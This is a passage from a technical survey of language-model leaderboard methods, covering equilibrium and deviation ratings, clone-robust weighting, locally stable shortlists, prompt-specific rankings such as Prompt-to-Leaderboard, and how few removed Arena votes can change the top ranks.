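The weights also depend on which systems take part. After Lanctot and colleagues added a human player and random play to the Atari data, the weight moved to Montezuma's Revenge (40%), Breakout (39%), Gopher (17%) and Asterix (3%). Only Breakout had positive weight both before and after the additions. The human replaced Dueling DQN in the four-way tie. The original eight agents stayed in almost the same order under the voting rules.

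Balduzzi and colleagues had also found a human player tied with the best agents, in a comparison of 20 agents across 54 games. They concluded that agents had seemed better than humans because the benchmark favoured games that suit agents. That may be true, but the tie is weak evidence for it, because Nash averaging often produces ties at the top and gives little weight to games that most agents have mastered.

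Nash averaging also needs scores on a common scale. Every agent's raw score in the Atari game Skiing is below −10,000, so without rescaling the task player would pick only Skiing.

Small changes in the data can change the ratings a lot. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C is slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all get the same rating. If a few votes put A slightly ahead instead, A is unbeaten and both players always pick it. B's rating then depends only on its results against A, so B drops from a tie for first to last place, losing the equivalent of 261 Elo points.

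### A game with three players

Nash averaging favours tasks on which the best systems do badly, but a prompt that every model answers badly does not help to rank them. Liu and colleagues therefore reward the choice of prompts that separate models. Their game has three players:

- the *prompt player* picks a prompt;
- the *king* picks a model;
- the *rebel* picks a model to challenge the king's.

A judge compares the two models' responses to the prompt. The king receives 1 for a clear win, ½ for a slight win, 0 for a tie, −½ for a slight loss, and −1 for a clear loss. The rebel receives the negative of the king's score. The prompt player receives the absolute value of that score, so a slight win for either model earns the prompt player ½.

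As an exception, the rebel receives −1 if it picks the same model as the king. Without this penalty, both could settle on one model, every payoff would be zero, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer any prompt.

A model's rating is its *regret*. This is the average payoff the king would get by always picking that model, while the other players keep to the equilibrium, minus the king's average payoff at equilibrium. If the king averages 0.3 at equilibrium and would average 0.1 by always picking a certain model, that model's rating is −0.2. No rating can be above zero, because the king can't gain by switching from the equilibrium to a single model. At a Nash equilibrium, every model the king sometimes picks has a rating of zero. Prompts get ratings in the same way.

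An equilibrium rating reflects how a model does against the rebel's preferred models on the prompts that best separate the leading models, rather than against an average opponent on an average prompt, as an Elo rating does.

Liu and colleagues also compute ratings from a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a coordinator draws all three choices together from a known distribution, and no player would gain by opting out before the draw and always making the same choice.

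### Choosing one equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so it matters less which one they play. In other games the choice can matter a lot. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, because no driver gains by switching sides alone.

In their main test, with 500 prompts and 17 models, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which no player randomizes. On one prompt, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro gets the maximum result against each of the other 16 models. If the prompt player picks that prompt and the king picks Gemini, both receive 1, the highest possible payoff. The rebel receives −1 with any model, so no player can gain by switching. Each of the 16 models the rebel could pick gives a separate equilibrium.

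Five combinations of prompt and king have this property: two with Gemini 1.5 Pro, two with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. An evaluator who chose the combination with Flash would rank Flash first because of a single prompt.

Liu and colleagues select an equilibrium by starting with players who choose almost at random, then gradually making them more responsive to payoffs. In nearly every game, this path leads to a single equilibrium. To check the result, they searched for other equilibria with random choices and found 127, each with different ratings. They then calculated the payoffs if the players aimed for different equilibria. The equilibrium their method selected gave the highest total payoff, so it was the least risky of the 128.

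However, adding clones changes where the path starts, so it may lead to a different equilibrium. Suppose a player has two options, A and B, and starts by choosing each with probability ½. If we add two copies of B and again start with equal probabilities, A gets ¼, while B and its copies get ¾ in total. With *b* versions of B, A starts with probability 1/(1 + *b*).

*Affinity entropy* corrects the starting point by measuring how evenly a player spreads probability over options that are really different. The version that Liu and colleagues used is

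*H* = 1 − Σᵢ (Σⱼ *Uᵢⱼxⱼ*)²,

where *xⱼ* is the probability of option *j*. The table *U* starts as a table of similarities between options, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two options always give the player the same payoff. Each column is then divided by the square root of the sum of its squares.

In the example, let A be completely different from B, and let B have *b* identical versions. Each column for a version of B contains *b* ones, which become 1/√*b* after the division. If *x*(A) is the probability of A and *x*(B) is the total probability of all versions of B, each of the *b* rows for B contributes *x*(B)²/*b* to the sum. Together they contribute *x*(B)², so

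*H* = 1 − *x*(A)² − *x*(B)².

The formula no longer contains the number of copies. *H* is highest when A has a probability of ½ and the versions of B have a total probability of ½, no matter how that half is divided among them. The path therefore starts from the same point with or without the copies.

Choosing the equilibrium with the highest ordinary entropy, as Nash averaging does, would not be enough here. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each loses 12. In the highest-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12.

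In another equilibrium, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. If both drivers get a second, identical option to go straight, the driver who goes straight can split probability between the two, which raises this equilibrium's total entropy to 0.693. The original equilibrium has 0.689, so adding the copy changes which equilibrium the rule selects.

### What happens when developers pursue a rating

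A rating can also affect which models developers build. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who care only about reaching first place. Each model has a level in each of several skills, and each prompt weights those skills. One model's advantage over another on a prompt is the weighted sum of the differences in their skill levels. In every round, a developer adds a new model that ranks first.

In one version of the simulation the prompts stay fixed, and in the other each round also adds the best of 64 random prompts. Under Elo, the best prompt is the one with the largest average gap between models, a criterion similar to the one behind Arena-Hard. Under the equilibrium method, it is the prompt with the highest equilibrium rating.

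Over 32 runs, developers who maximised Elo produced models that specialised in fewer and fewer skills. Adding prompts strengthened this trend. With equilibrium ratings, models and prompts continued to cover a variety of skills.

Suppose coding has 50% of the average weight across prompts, writing has 30% and mathematics has 20%. One extra unit of coding skill raises a model's average advantage by 0.5, while a unit of mathematics raises it by only 0.2, so improving at coding is the fastest way to rise in the Elo ranking. As models come to differ most in coding, coding prompts separate them best, so the search for new prompts adds more coding prompts. The equilibrium method instead moves the weight to other skills once the leading models are equally good at coding, because coding prompts then no longer separate them.

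The simulation probably exaggerates how much developers would specialise, because in it a skill never becomes harder to improve, and because real developers have customers who want more than one skill. The incentive it identifies is plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effect of leaderboards from everything else that shapes a model using real data.

### Adding hostile prompts to Arena-Hard

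Liu and colleagues ran their test on real models with the 500 prompts from the first version of Arena-Hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of the 17 models eight times on every prompt, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 verdicts.

With the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings mostly matched Elo, though a few models moved one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first, but under the coarse correlated equilibrium it shared first place with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

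The researchers then tried to lower Gemini's rank by adding copies of prompts on which it had done badly. The probability of copying a prompt was proportional to

e^(−10*u*),

where *u* is Gemini's average result on that prompt against a randomly chosen model. A prompt on which its result was 0.5 lower was therefore about 148 times as likely to be copied. With 250 copies added, Gemini fell sharply in the Elo ranking. Under both equilibrium ratings it stayed in first place, or tied for it, even with 500 copies. When the researchers chose the equilibria with ordinary entropy instead of affinity entropy, the copies did change the rankings.

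The equilibrium ratings stayed stable, as expected, because the method is designed to ignore exact copies. The test mainly confirms that the approximate calculation preserves this property. The drop under Elo shows the effect unlimited repetition can have, but the 250 copies made up a third of the enlarged prompt set. An attacker would need a very large number of votes to reach that share on Arena, which also limits how many votes it counts on its most frequent prompts.

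Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top-ranked model, so self-preference may have helped it reach first place. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as objective. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because both methods used the same verdicts before and after the researchers added the copies.

Attackers could also reword a prompt instead of copying it. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) points out that guarantees for exact copies no longer apply once a copy contains even slight noise. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the payoffs on the copied prompts by random amounts of up to 0.01. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts.

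Rewording would probably change the payoffs more than the noise in the test did. Each payoff is an average of eight verdicts, so moving one verdict by half a point changes the payoff by 0.0625, six times the largest noise tested. New wording would also lead to new responses, which could change several verdicts at once.

Equilibrium ratings remove the benefit of repeating a prompt, but an attacker could instead write a prompt unlike any of the others. Liu and colleagues found that the few prompts that best separate the leading models strongly influenced the equilibrium ratings. One new prompt on which a leading model fails could therefore receive a lot of weight, so these ratings may increase the benefit of finding such a prompt.

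The ratings can also be broken down by opponent. Under the coarse correlated equilibrium, comparisons with their own families raised the three top models' ratings most, while comparisons with Mistral and Llama models lowered all three. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may release models that compare well with their own earlier or smaller ones. Another possible explanation is that the stronger of two related models wins more often than their scores predict, as Bakshi and colleagues found on Arena.

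### Should a repeated prompt count more than once?

Lanctot and colleagues disagree that a ranking method should ignore repeated tasks. Evaluators can repeat an important task to give it more weight, as Lanctot and colleagues did with HELM's toxicity metric, but this has no effect if copies can never change the result.

Liu and colleagues agree that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, in which a view counts for more when more people hold it. But they argue that protecting only against cloned models is not enough for a platform that accepts prompts from anyone. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) add that a user can submit the same prompt any number of times, and that Arena's users may not represent everyone who uses language models.

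Whether a rating should count repeated prompts depends on why they are repeated. A thousand requests for help with an email are evidence of demand if they come from a thousand people, but not if one person sent them all. If half of all real requests resemble task 3 in the example with three systems, C gives users the best results on average, and a rating that ignores repetition does not reflect this. A table of results does not show whether repetition reflects demand, because it does not record who sent each prompt or why.

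The method also treats two prompts as copies if they produce the same payoffs for every pair of models, even if one asks for a poem and the other for a database query. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores differences between tasks that do not affect the models' results. This is reasonable for finding which abilities separate the models, but not for estimating how satisfied a typical user will be.

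If a leaderboard is meant to reflect what its users want, requests from different people should count separately. Limits on duplicates and checks for unusual voters deal with abuse more directly than a method that ignores all repetition. Equilibrium ratings are more useful as a second ranking when nobody knows how the prompts were chosen. If a model ranks much lower under them than under Elo, its Elo position may be due to a type of prompt that is common in the data.

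### Other ways to discount copies

Marris and colleagues avoid having to choose an equilibrium. Their *deviation rating* is based on how much a player would gain, on average, by abandoning the coordinator's choices and always picking one particular model or prompt. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the joint distribution of choices that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible.
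2. Fix the gains that reach this maximum, and use them as the ratings of the corresponding models or prompts.
3. Make the largest of the remaining gains as small as possible, without changing the fixed ones.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until every model and prompt has a rating.

Each round is a linear program. A clone always has the same gain as the original, so it adds no new condition and doesn't change any rating. Several distributions may produce the same gains, but the ratings are still unique. In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

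Marris and colleagues tested the method on LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks with answer keys. Two players each picked a model and received that model's score minus the other's, while a third picked the task and received the size of the difference. Simple averages and Elo gave nearly identical ratings. Under the deviation rating, four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, Claude was particularly good at generating code and Gemini at summarising.

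Users can learn from such a tie that the best model depends on the task, but it does not help someone who needs one model for everything. The method can also change ranks substantially. On Atari data with 20 competitors, the human player ranked 18th by average score but 7th by this method.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the average and change only the weights. An evaluator chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and tasks that are close together share some of their weight. Every task keeps a positive weight, unlike in Nash averaging. In the example with three systems, suppose tasks 3 and 3b each get one sixth of the weight and the other two tasks get one third each. The averages are then 86.2 for A, 84.8 for B and 83.8 for C, which restores the original order.

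Sharing weight consistently among near-copies is hard. Suppose one task is distinct and three others are nearly identical. The distinct task gets ½, and if the other three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems natural to give those two ⅛ each and the third ¼. But when all three are very close together, moving them only slightly can turn one arrangement into the other, and the weights then change a lot. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore let a new copy change the weights of tasks near it, as long as it hardly affects distant ones.

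The approach also needs a good measure of the distance between prompts, which the evaluator must choose. If the distance depends on what the prompts ask for, a request for a poem and a request for a database query stay separate even when they produce the same results.

### The cost of a complete table

The three-player game needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. Arena usually has only one comparison per prompt, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench. Comparing every pair of models in Arena's 2023–2024 log once on each of 500 prompts would take 4.1 million votes, more than twice the number in the log.

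Model judges make a complete table possible, but the number of verdicts needed grows with the square of the number of models. With 50 models, 10,000 prompts and eight verdicts per comparison, a complete table would require 98 million verdicts. Liu and colleagues report that their software can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but that handling many more would be difficult.

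Scoring each response separately would reduce the test with 17 models and 500 prompts from 544,000 verdicts to 8,500 scores, and the differences between scores would fill the table. Marris and colleagues used LiveBench's scores this way, and a reward model could supply scores for open-ended prompts. However, the prompt player favors prompts with the largest differences between models, and some of those differences may be the scorer's mistakes. An equilibrium could therefore give such mistakes more weight than an average over all prompts, which would dilute them.

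Evaluators could also collect only the most useful results. In 2026, Lanctot and colleagues adapted Nash averaging and several voting methods to choose the next task and pair of agents to test. They found that Elo reliably reduced ranking errors when data was limited, despite its known theoretical flaws.

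## Leaderboards for users who want different things

Equilibrium ratings change how much each prompt counts, but they still combine everyone's verdicts on a prompt into one result. If users want different things, the combined result can hide a large group whose favourite model ranks far from the top.

### Two populations with the same margins

Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate the problem with six models and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of users rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The second population consists of ten equal groups, each with its own ranking:

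| A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, F, D, E | B, E, D, F, A, C | C, B, D, F, E, A |
| A, E, B, F, D, C | B, C, E, F, A, D | C, D, A, F, B, E |
| A, D, E, F, C, B | B, C, E, F, D, A | |
| A, D, E, F, B, C | | |
| A, C, D, F, E, B | | |

In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. The margin matrices are therefore identical, and Bradley–Terry, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny–Young, ranked pairs and Schulze all rank the models from A to F for both. A maximal lottery always picks A. Any other rule that uses only pairwise totals must also treat the two populations alike, however many votes it counts.

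Suppose each user tries the top three models, A, B and C, and keeps the one they like best. In the first population, these are the three models that 40% of users like least, while in the second, every user's favourite is among them.

A platform needs at least two answers from the same person to tell the populations apart. In both populations, 40% of users prefer F to A and 40% prefer F to B, but these are the same users in the first population and entirely different users in the second. Arena's public log links votes by the same user, but users cast so few votes on average that hardly any will have judged two particular pairs.

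### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a standard called *local stability* from the theory of committee elections. A list of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The threshold is 1/*k* because any larger group is big enough to claim one of the *k* places. A ranking is locally stable if its top *k* models meet this standard for every *k*.

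The *stability ratio* is *k* times the largest share of users who prefer one excluded model to the whole list, so a list with a ratio above 1 fails the standard. In the first population, 40% prefer F to all of A, B and C, which gives a ratio of 1.2. The ratio rises to 1.6 for the top four and 2 for the top five. Moving F to second place solves the problem, because every user's favourite is either A or F.

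The robust lotteries described earlier protect only groups that an evaluator defined in advance, while local stability protects any large enough group that agrees on an excluded model, even if nobody knows what its members have in common.

The standard has other weaknesses. For *k* = 1 the limit is 100% of users, so any model can come first. In the first population, a ranking that starts with F and then A is locally stable, although 60% of users like F least. The standard counts how many users prefer an excluded model but ignores how much they prefer it. It also does not give a larger group more than one place. Haghtalab and colleagues discuss a stricter rule that does, but they prove that it can be impossible to check whether a list of *k* models meets that rule, even if users rank any *k* models at a time.

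### Choosing a list in rounds

A locally stable list does not always exist. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) gives an example with cyclic preferences in which no list of three models is locally stable. But there is always a *stable lottery*, a way of drawing a list of *k* models at random so that, for any given model, the average chance that a user prefers it to the list drawn is at most 1/*k*.

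The argument is similar to the one for maximal lotteries and uses a game in which one player picks a challenger at random and the other picks a list of *k* models. Whatever probabilities the first player uses, the second can draw *k* models with the same probabilities. The challenger is then one of *k* + 1 models drawn in the same way, so a user prefers it to all the others with probability at most 1/(*k* + 1). By the minimax theorem, a single lottery over lists can do at least this well against every challenger.

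*Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) turned these lotteries into a method for choosing one fixed list. It assumes that every user's complete ranking is known. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted it to a platform that can ask each user only some comparisons. Leaving out small corrections for sampling error, their method works as follows:

1. Set aside half of the *k* places for this round, and find a stable lottery over lists of that size.
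2. Call a user satisfied with a list if it is at least as good, for that user, as a quarter of the lists the lottery might draw. Users compare two lists by their favourite model on each.
3. Among the lists the lottery might draw, choose the one that satisfies the most users, and add its models to the final list.
4. Repeat with the unsatisfied users and half as many places, until all *k* places are full.

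A list of eight models is built in four rounds, which add four, two, one and one models. Each round leaves at most about a quarter of its users unsatisfied, because any one user would find a list drawn from the lottery unsatisfactory at most a quarter of the time. At least one list must therefore be unsatisfactory to no more than a quarter of users.

The method also limits complaints from satisfied users. In a round that fills *j* places, at most 4/*j* of the round's users can be satisfied and still prefer a given excluded model X to the chosen list. Each of these users must also prefer X to at least a quarter of the lottery's lists. If there were more of them, X would beat a randomly drawn list more than 1/*j* of the time, which cannot happen in a stable lottery.

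The first round fills *k*/2 places, so at most 8/*k* of users can have such a complaint. The second round has half as many places but only a quarter of the users, so it adds at most 4/*k*. Later rounds add at most 2/*k*, 1/*k* and so on, so the total is below 16/*k*.

This guarantee is 16 times weaker than local stability. For a list of 16 models or fewer, it holds even if every user complains, so it ensures nothing about the top of a leaderboard. The argument for using the method depends on its experimental results.

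### From lists to a ranking

Lists chosen separately for different values of *k* may not be nested, since the best list of four models may omit one from the best list of three. Haghtalab and colleagues offer two solutions.

The *checkpoint* method chooses separate lists of one, two, four, eight models and so on. It ranks the model from the first list first, then adds each longer list's new models as a block. The order within a block is arbitrary, so a leaderboard could show its models as tied. Any top-*k* list then contains a complete checkpoint list at least a quarter as long, which weakens the guarantee by another factor of four.

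The *one-at-a-time* method runs the selection procedure repeatedly to fill one place per round. It chooses each new model for the users whom the earlier ones did not satisfy, and the order of selection becomes the ranking. It has no comparable guarantee, but it did slightly better in the experiments.

The comparisons needed from each user grow roughly in proportion to *k*, because users have to find their favourite on each list they compare. In an example run with 20 models, the checkpoint method sampled 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and a maximum of 95. The one-at-a-time method sampled 74,150, who made a median of 5 and a maximum of 45.

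Both methods choose which pairs to show a user based on that user's earlier answers and the lists chosen so far, so they can't run on votes that Arena has already collected.

### A test with simulated Arena users

Haghtalab and colleagues instead built an artificial population from Arena's 2025 release of about 140,000 comparisons. They kept the 20 models with the highest Bradley–Terry scores and fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belonged to one category, and larger categories had more users.

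Each user's ranking was a random variation on their category's ranking, with probability proportional to *φ*^*d*, where *d* is the Kendall-tau distance between the two. A higher *φ* makes users within a category differ more. At *φ* = 0.1, a user reverses two neighbouring models in the category's ranking 9% of the time. This rises to 33% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.9, which is close to random.

| Diversity | Bradley–Terry | Checkpoint and one-at-a-time |
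|---|---|---|
| Low (*φ* = 0.1) | unstable for the top 4 and top 5 | stable for every *k* |
| Middle (*φ* = 0.5) | unstable for the top 5 | stable for every *k* |
| High (*φ* = 0.9) | stable for every *k* | stable for every *k* |

The failures at low diversity seem to come from one model, a March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bradley–Terry ranked it sixth, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o, Grok-3, o3 and DeepSeek R1, but it came first in the two largest categories, which together have 30% of the users. At low diversity, about nine in ten of these users still rank it first, which is about 27% of all users. This is above the limits of 25% for four models and 20% for five, but below the 33% limit for three.

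Most of the users who count as excluded can still find a close second choice at the top of the Bradley–Terry list. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the second choice in one of the two categories and ChatGPT-4o in the other, and Bradley–Terry ranks these two models first and second. In an example run, the one-at-a-time method put Gemini 2.5 Pro and its preview version in the first two places, while Grok-3 fell from third to eighth. That ranking satisfies local stability but doesn't offer users much more variety.

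The simulation may also exaggerate disagreement. The smallest categories each have about 2% of the comparisons, so their rankings are noisy, and the simulation treats that noise as real differences in taste. On the other hand, it assumes each category has one typical ranking, which leaves out users who disagree about the same kind of prompt. The simulated users also answer consistently, which real people may not. The test shows that Bradley–Terry can break local stability with realistic category rankings, but not how often this happens among real people.

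### How much real users differ

The HUMAINE dataset provides better evidence of disagreement. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States who compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Sampling error contributes to all three figures, but it is unlikely to explain why the one for age is so much larger.

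Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among the older groups in both countries. The groups therefore disagreed more about which other models belong near the top than about the overall winner.

Rankings for individual users seem to disagree much more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo.

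Most of this gap could be noise. The users averaged 59 prompts, so each user judged a typical model about six times. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Even users with identical tastes would produce very different rankings from so few votes. The large difference between Elo and Bradley–Terry on the same votes also suggests the individual rankings are unreliable.

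### Separate rankings by category

Category rankings like Arena's also serve users with different needs. They require no new voting rule, and readers can choose the list that matches their task.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* measures how much the order changes between categories. It uses the same Arena release as the simulation and estimates the ranks of ten models for prompts with a single category tag. The table gives some of these ranks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

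| Model | Code | Maths | Creativity | Specificity | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 1 (1–4) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 9 (4–10) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–6) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 7 (4–10) |

Grok-4 and Qwen-Max change places by a large margin, and their rank intervals do not overlap for prompts tagged only with "specificity". Most other intervals are too wide to show which model ranks higher. In maths, the first three models all have an interval from first to seventh place. The study reports 100 intervals, so a few would miss the true rank even if the method worked as intended. Many prompts also have several tags, so the ranking for a single tag is partly an extrapolation.

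Narrower categories make the shortage of votes worse. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of SQL, a database query language, which accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and therefore close to a million votes in total. A new model with 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, would have about six on SQL.

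### A ranking for each prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids this shortage by learning from similar prompts. Frick and colleagues take a small language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models. They trained this network on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The scores predict votes by the usual formula but change with the prompt. If they were the same for every prompt, this would be an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Because the network's only input is the prompt, it can rank the models before any of them has responded.

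The predicted rankings vary a lot by topic. OpenAI's o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. The larger o1 was far ahead of GPT-4o mini in mathematics and about level with it on some creative tasks. On 41,507 held-out comparisons, the prompt-specific scores predicted votes much better than one overall set of scores. This improvement was several times as large as the overall scores' improvement over guessing.

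Frick and colleagues also tested the rankings on live users in January 2025. They built a *router*, which sends each prompt to the model ranked highest for that prompt, and entered it on Arena as if it were a single model. The best version ranked first with a score of 1389, while the strongest of the 34 models it could choose from scored 1364. With a 25-point lead, the router would win only about 54% of comparisons with that model. On the LiveBench benchmark, another version scored 59.3, and the best single model scored 59.2.

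The method can also produce a ranking for a person or company from a sample of their prompts. Averaging the scores across those prompts could give the wrong order. Suppose model A leads model B by 800 points on one prompt in five and trails by 100 points on the rest. A's average score is 80 points higher, but it wins only 49% of the comparisons. Frick and colleagues instead average the predicted win rates and fit a new Bradley–Terry model to them. For Chinese prompts and for maths, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one based on actual votes.

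However, Prompt-to-Leaderboard gives everyone who types the same prompt the same ranking, so it can represent people who ask for different things but not people who want different answers to the same request. If the first population in the six-model example split 60% to 40% on every prompt, Prompt-to-Leaderboard would rank A first and F last each time.

### One representative list or many specific ones

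A few rankings might offer a compromise. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to different subsets of Arena's votes and looked for a small set of rankings that "covers" most of the votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

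This does not show that users fall into five groups. Each vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, so the matching ranking is picked after the vote is known. Two opposite rankings with very large gaps between models would cover every vote that named a winner, whatever the users wanted. Some of the rankings may also be based on as few as 50 votes for 52 models, which can produce large gaps by chance.

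Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate how much users could gain from more specific choices. They fitted a statistical model of preferences to Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, with separate terms for the accuracy and style of a response, the type of prompt, and the user's tastes. They then predicted how often different ways of choosing among ten models would beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro:

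| What guides the choice | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the ten responses | 54% |
| The user's tastes, with one model for all prompts | 55% |
| The user's tastes, the prompt and the ten responses | 65% |

The router reaches 65% only when it can choose after all ten models have responded. A leaderboard has to recommend a model in advance, which makes the gains much smaller. Choosing from the prompt alone gave 50%, no better than always using Gemini. Choosing one model per user, with tastes learned from 40 earlier comparisons, gave 53%, and combining the two methods gave 54%.

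These are predictions from a fit that treats each vote separately and describes each prompt with only three numbers, so some apparent differences between users may be differences between prompts. Still, the predicted advantage of choosing in advance is about as small as the one Frick and colleagues' router achieved with real voters. Many differences in taste are also about style, which users can request directly. When Fradkin and colleagues added a description of the user's tastes to Gemini's instructions, its predicted win rate against its own original responses was 68%.

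For someone with a known task, a ranking for that kind of prompt is more useful than a representative list, as long as the ranking shows which differences are too small to resolve. A representative list suits someone who plans to try several models and doesn't know which group of users they belong to. The list needs a clear label, because its second model may be included for a minority and could be a poor choice for everyone else. In the six-model example, F belongs on a shortlist of three, but calling it the second-best model would mislead 60% of users.

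A platform that wanted to publish such a shortlist would also need people to cast more votes each. The checkpoint method needs a couple of dozen votes from a typical user, but Arena's visitors usually leave after a few. Paid participants like HUMAINE's could supply enough votes, which would also show whether real groups are as cohesive as the simulated ones.

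## How rankings depend on which prompts, models and votes are sampled

Every ranking or shortlist depends on which votes were collected. If Arena discarded its votes and collected the same number again, the order could change by chance, just as two opinion polls in the same week can give different results. The order could also change because users sent different prompts, such as more code or less English, or because Arena treated some models differently, such as by showing them more often. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for a different mix of prompts or unequal treatment of models.

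The gaps between leading models show how large these changes are. In the March 2026 figures from Hays and colleagues, 56 points separate the first model from the twentieth, which would be about 3 points per place if the models were evenly spaced.

### What a confidence interval covers

With gaps this small, chance alone reorders many models. The table shows how often random error would put two models in the wrong order if neighboring ranks were 3 points apart. The calculation assumes that each model has the same number of votes, there are no ties, and the two scores vary independently.

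| Votes per model | Neighbours | Five places apart | Ten places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 15% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Confidence intervals cover this kind of error, but the usual calculation assumes that each vote is independent of the others. Real votes are not fully independent, because one person may judge several prompts and many prompts resemble one another. Five versions of the same programming question say less about a model than five unrelated questions. If votes come in groups of *g*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

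1 + (*g* − 1)*r*.

If votes come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the variance is 1.8 times what it would be for independent votes, so the correct confidence interval is 34% wider than the usual one. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole groups, such as all the votes from one user, instead of single votes. Most Arena users cast too few votes for the correlation to matter much, but the most active ones cast a large share of the total.

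Even a correct interval assumes a fixed mix of prompts and list of models. It doesn't measure how the ranking would change if next year's users asked for different things, or if a developer had published a different version of its model.

### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Their method takes a shortcut:

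1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Pick one model inside the top *k* and one outside it, starting with the two whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
5. Fit the model again and check whether the order has changed. If not, try the next pair.

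Because of the last step, every change the method finds is real. It can still miss changes, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none seems important alone.

Votes with unexpected results have the most influence on a model's score. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes and wins about 70% of them. Removing a loss to an opponent it had a 95% chance of beating raises its score by about a quarter of a point. Removing a win against the same opponent lowers its score by only a nineteenth as much.

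Two preview versions of GPT-4 held first and second place in a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, and removing two of those votes made them swap. In each, a user had preferred a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B, to one of the previews. The prompts were a question about how to package Python code and a request for C++ project ideas. Huang and colleagues showed the responses to GPT-5.1, which judged both times that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 response. The votes may have been mistakes, but the method used to find them selects surprising results, so the votes it finds will usually look odd.

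The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change first place in each dataset.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, text | model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
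| MT-Bench | model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

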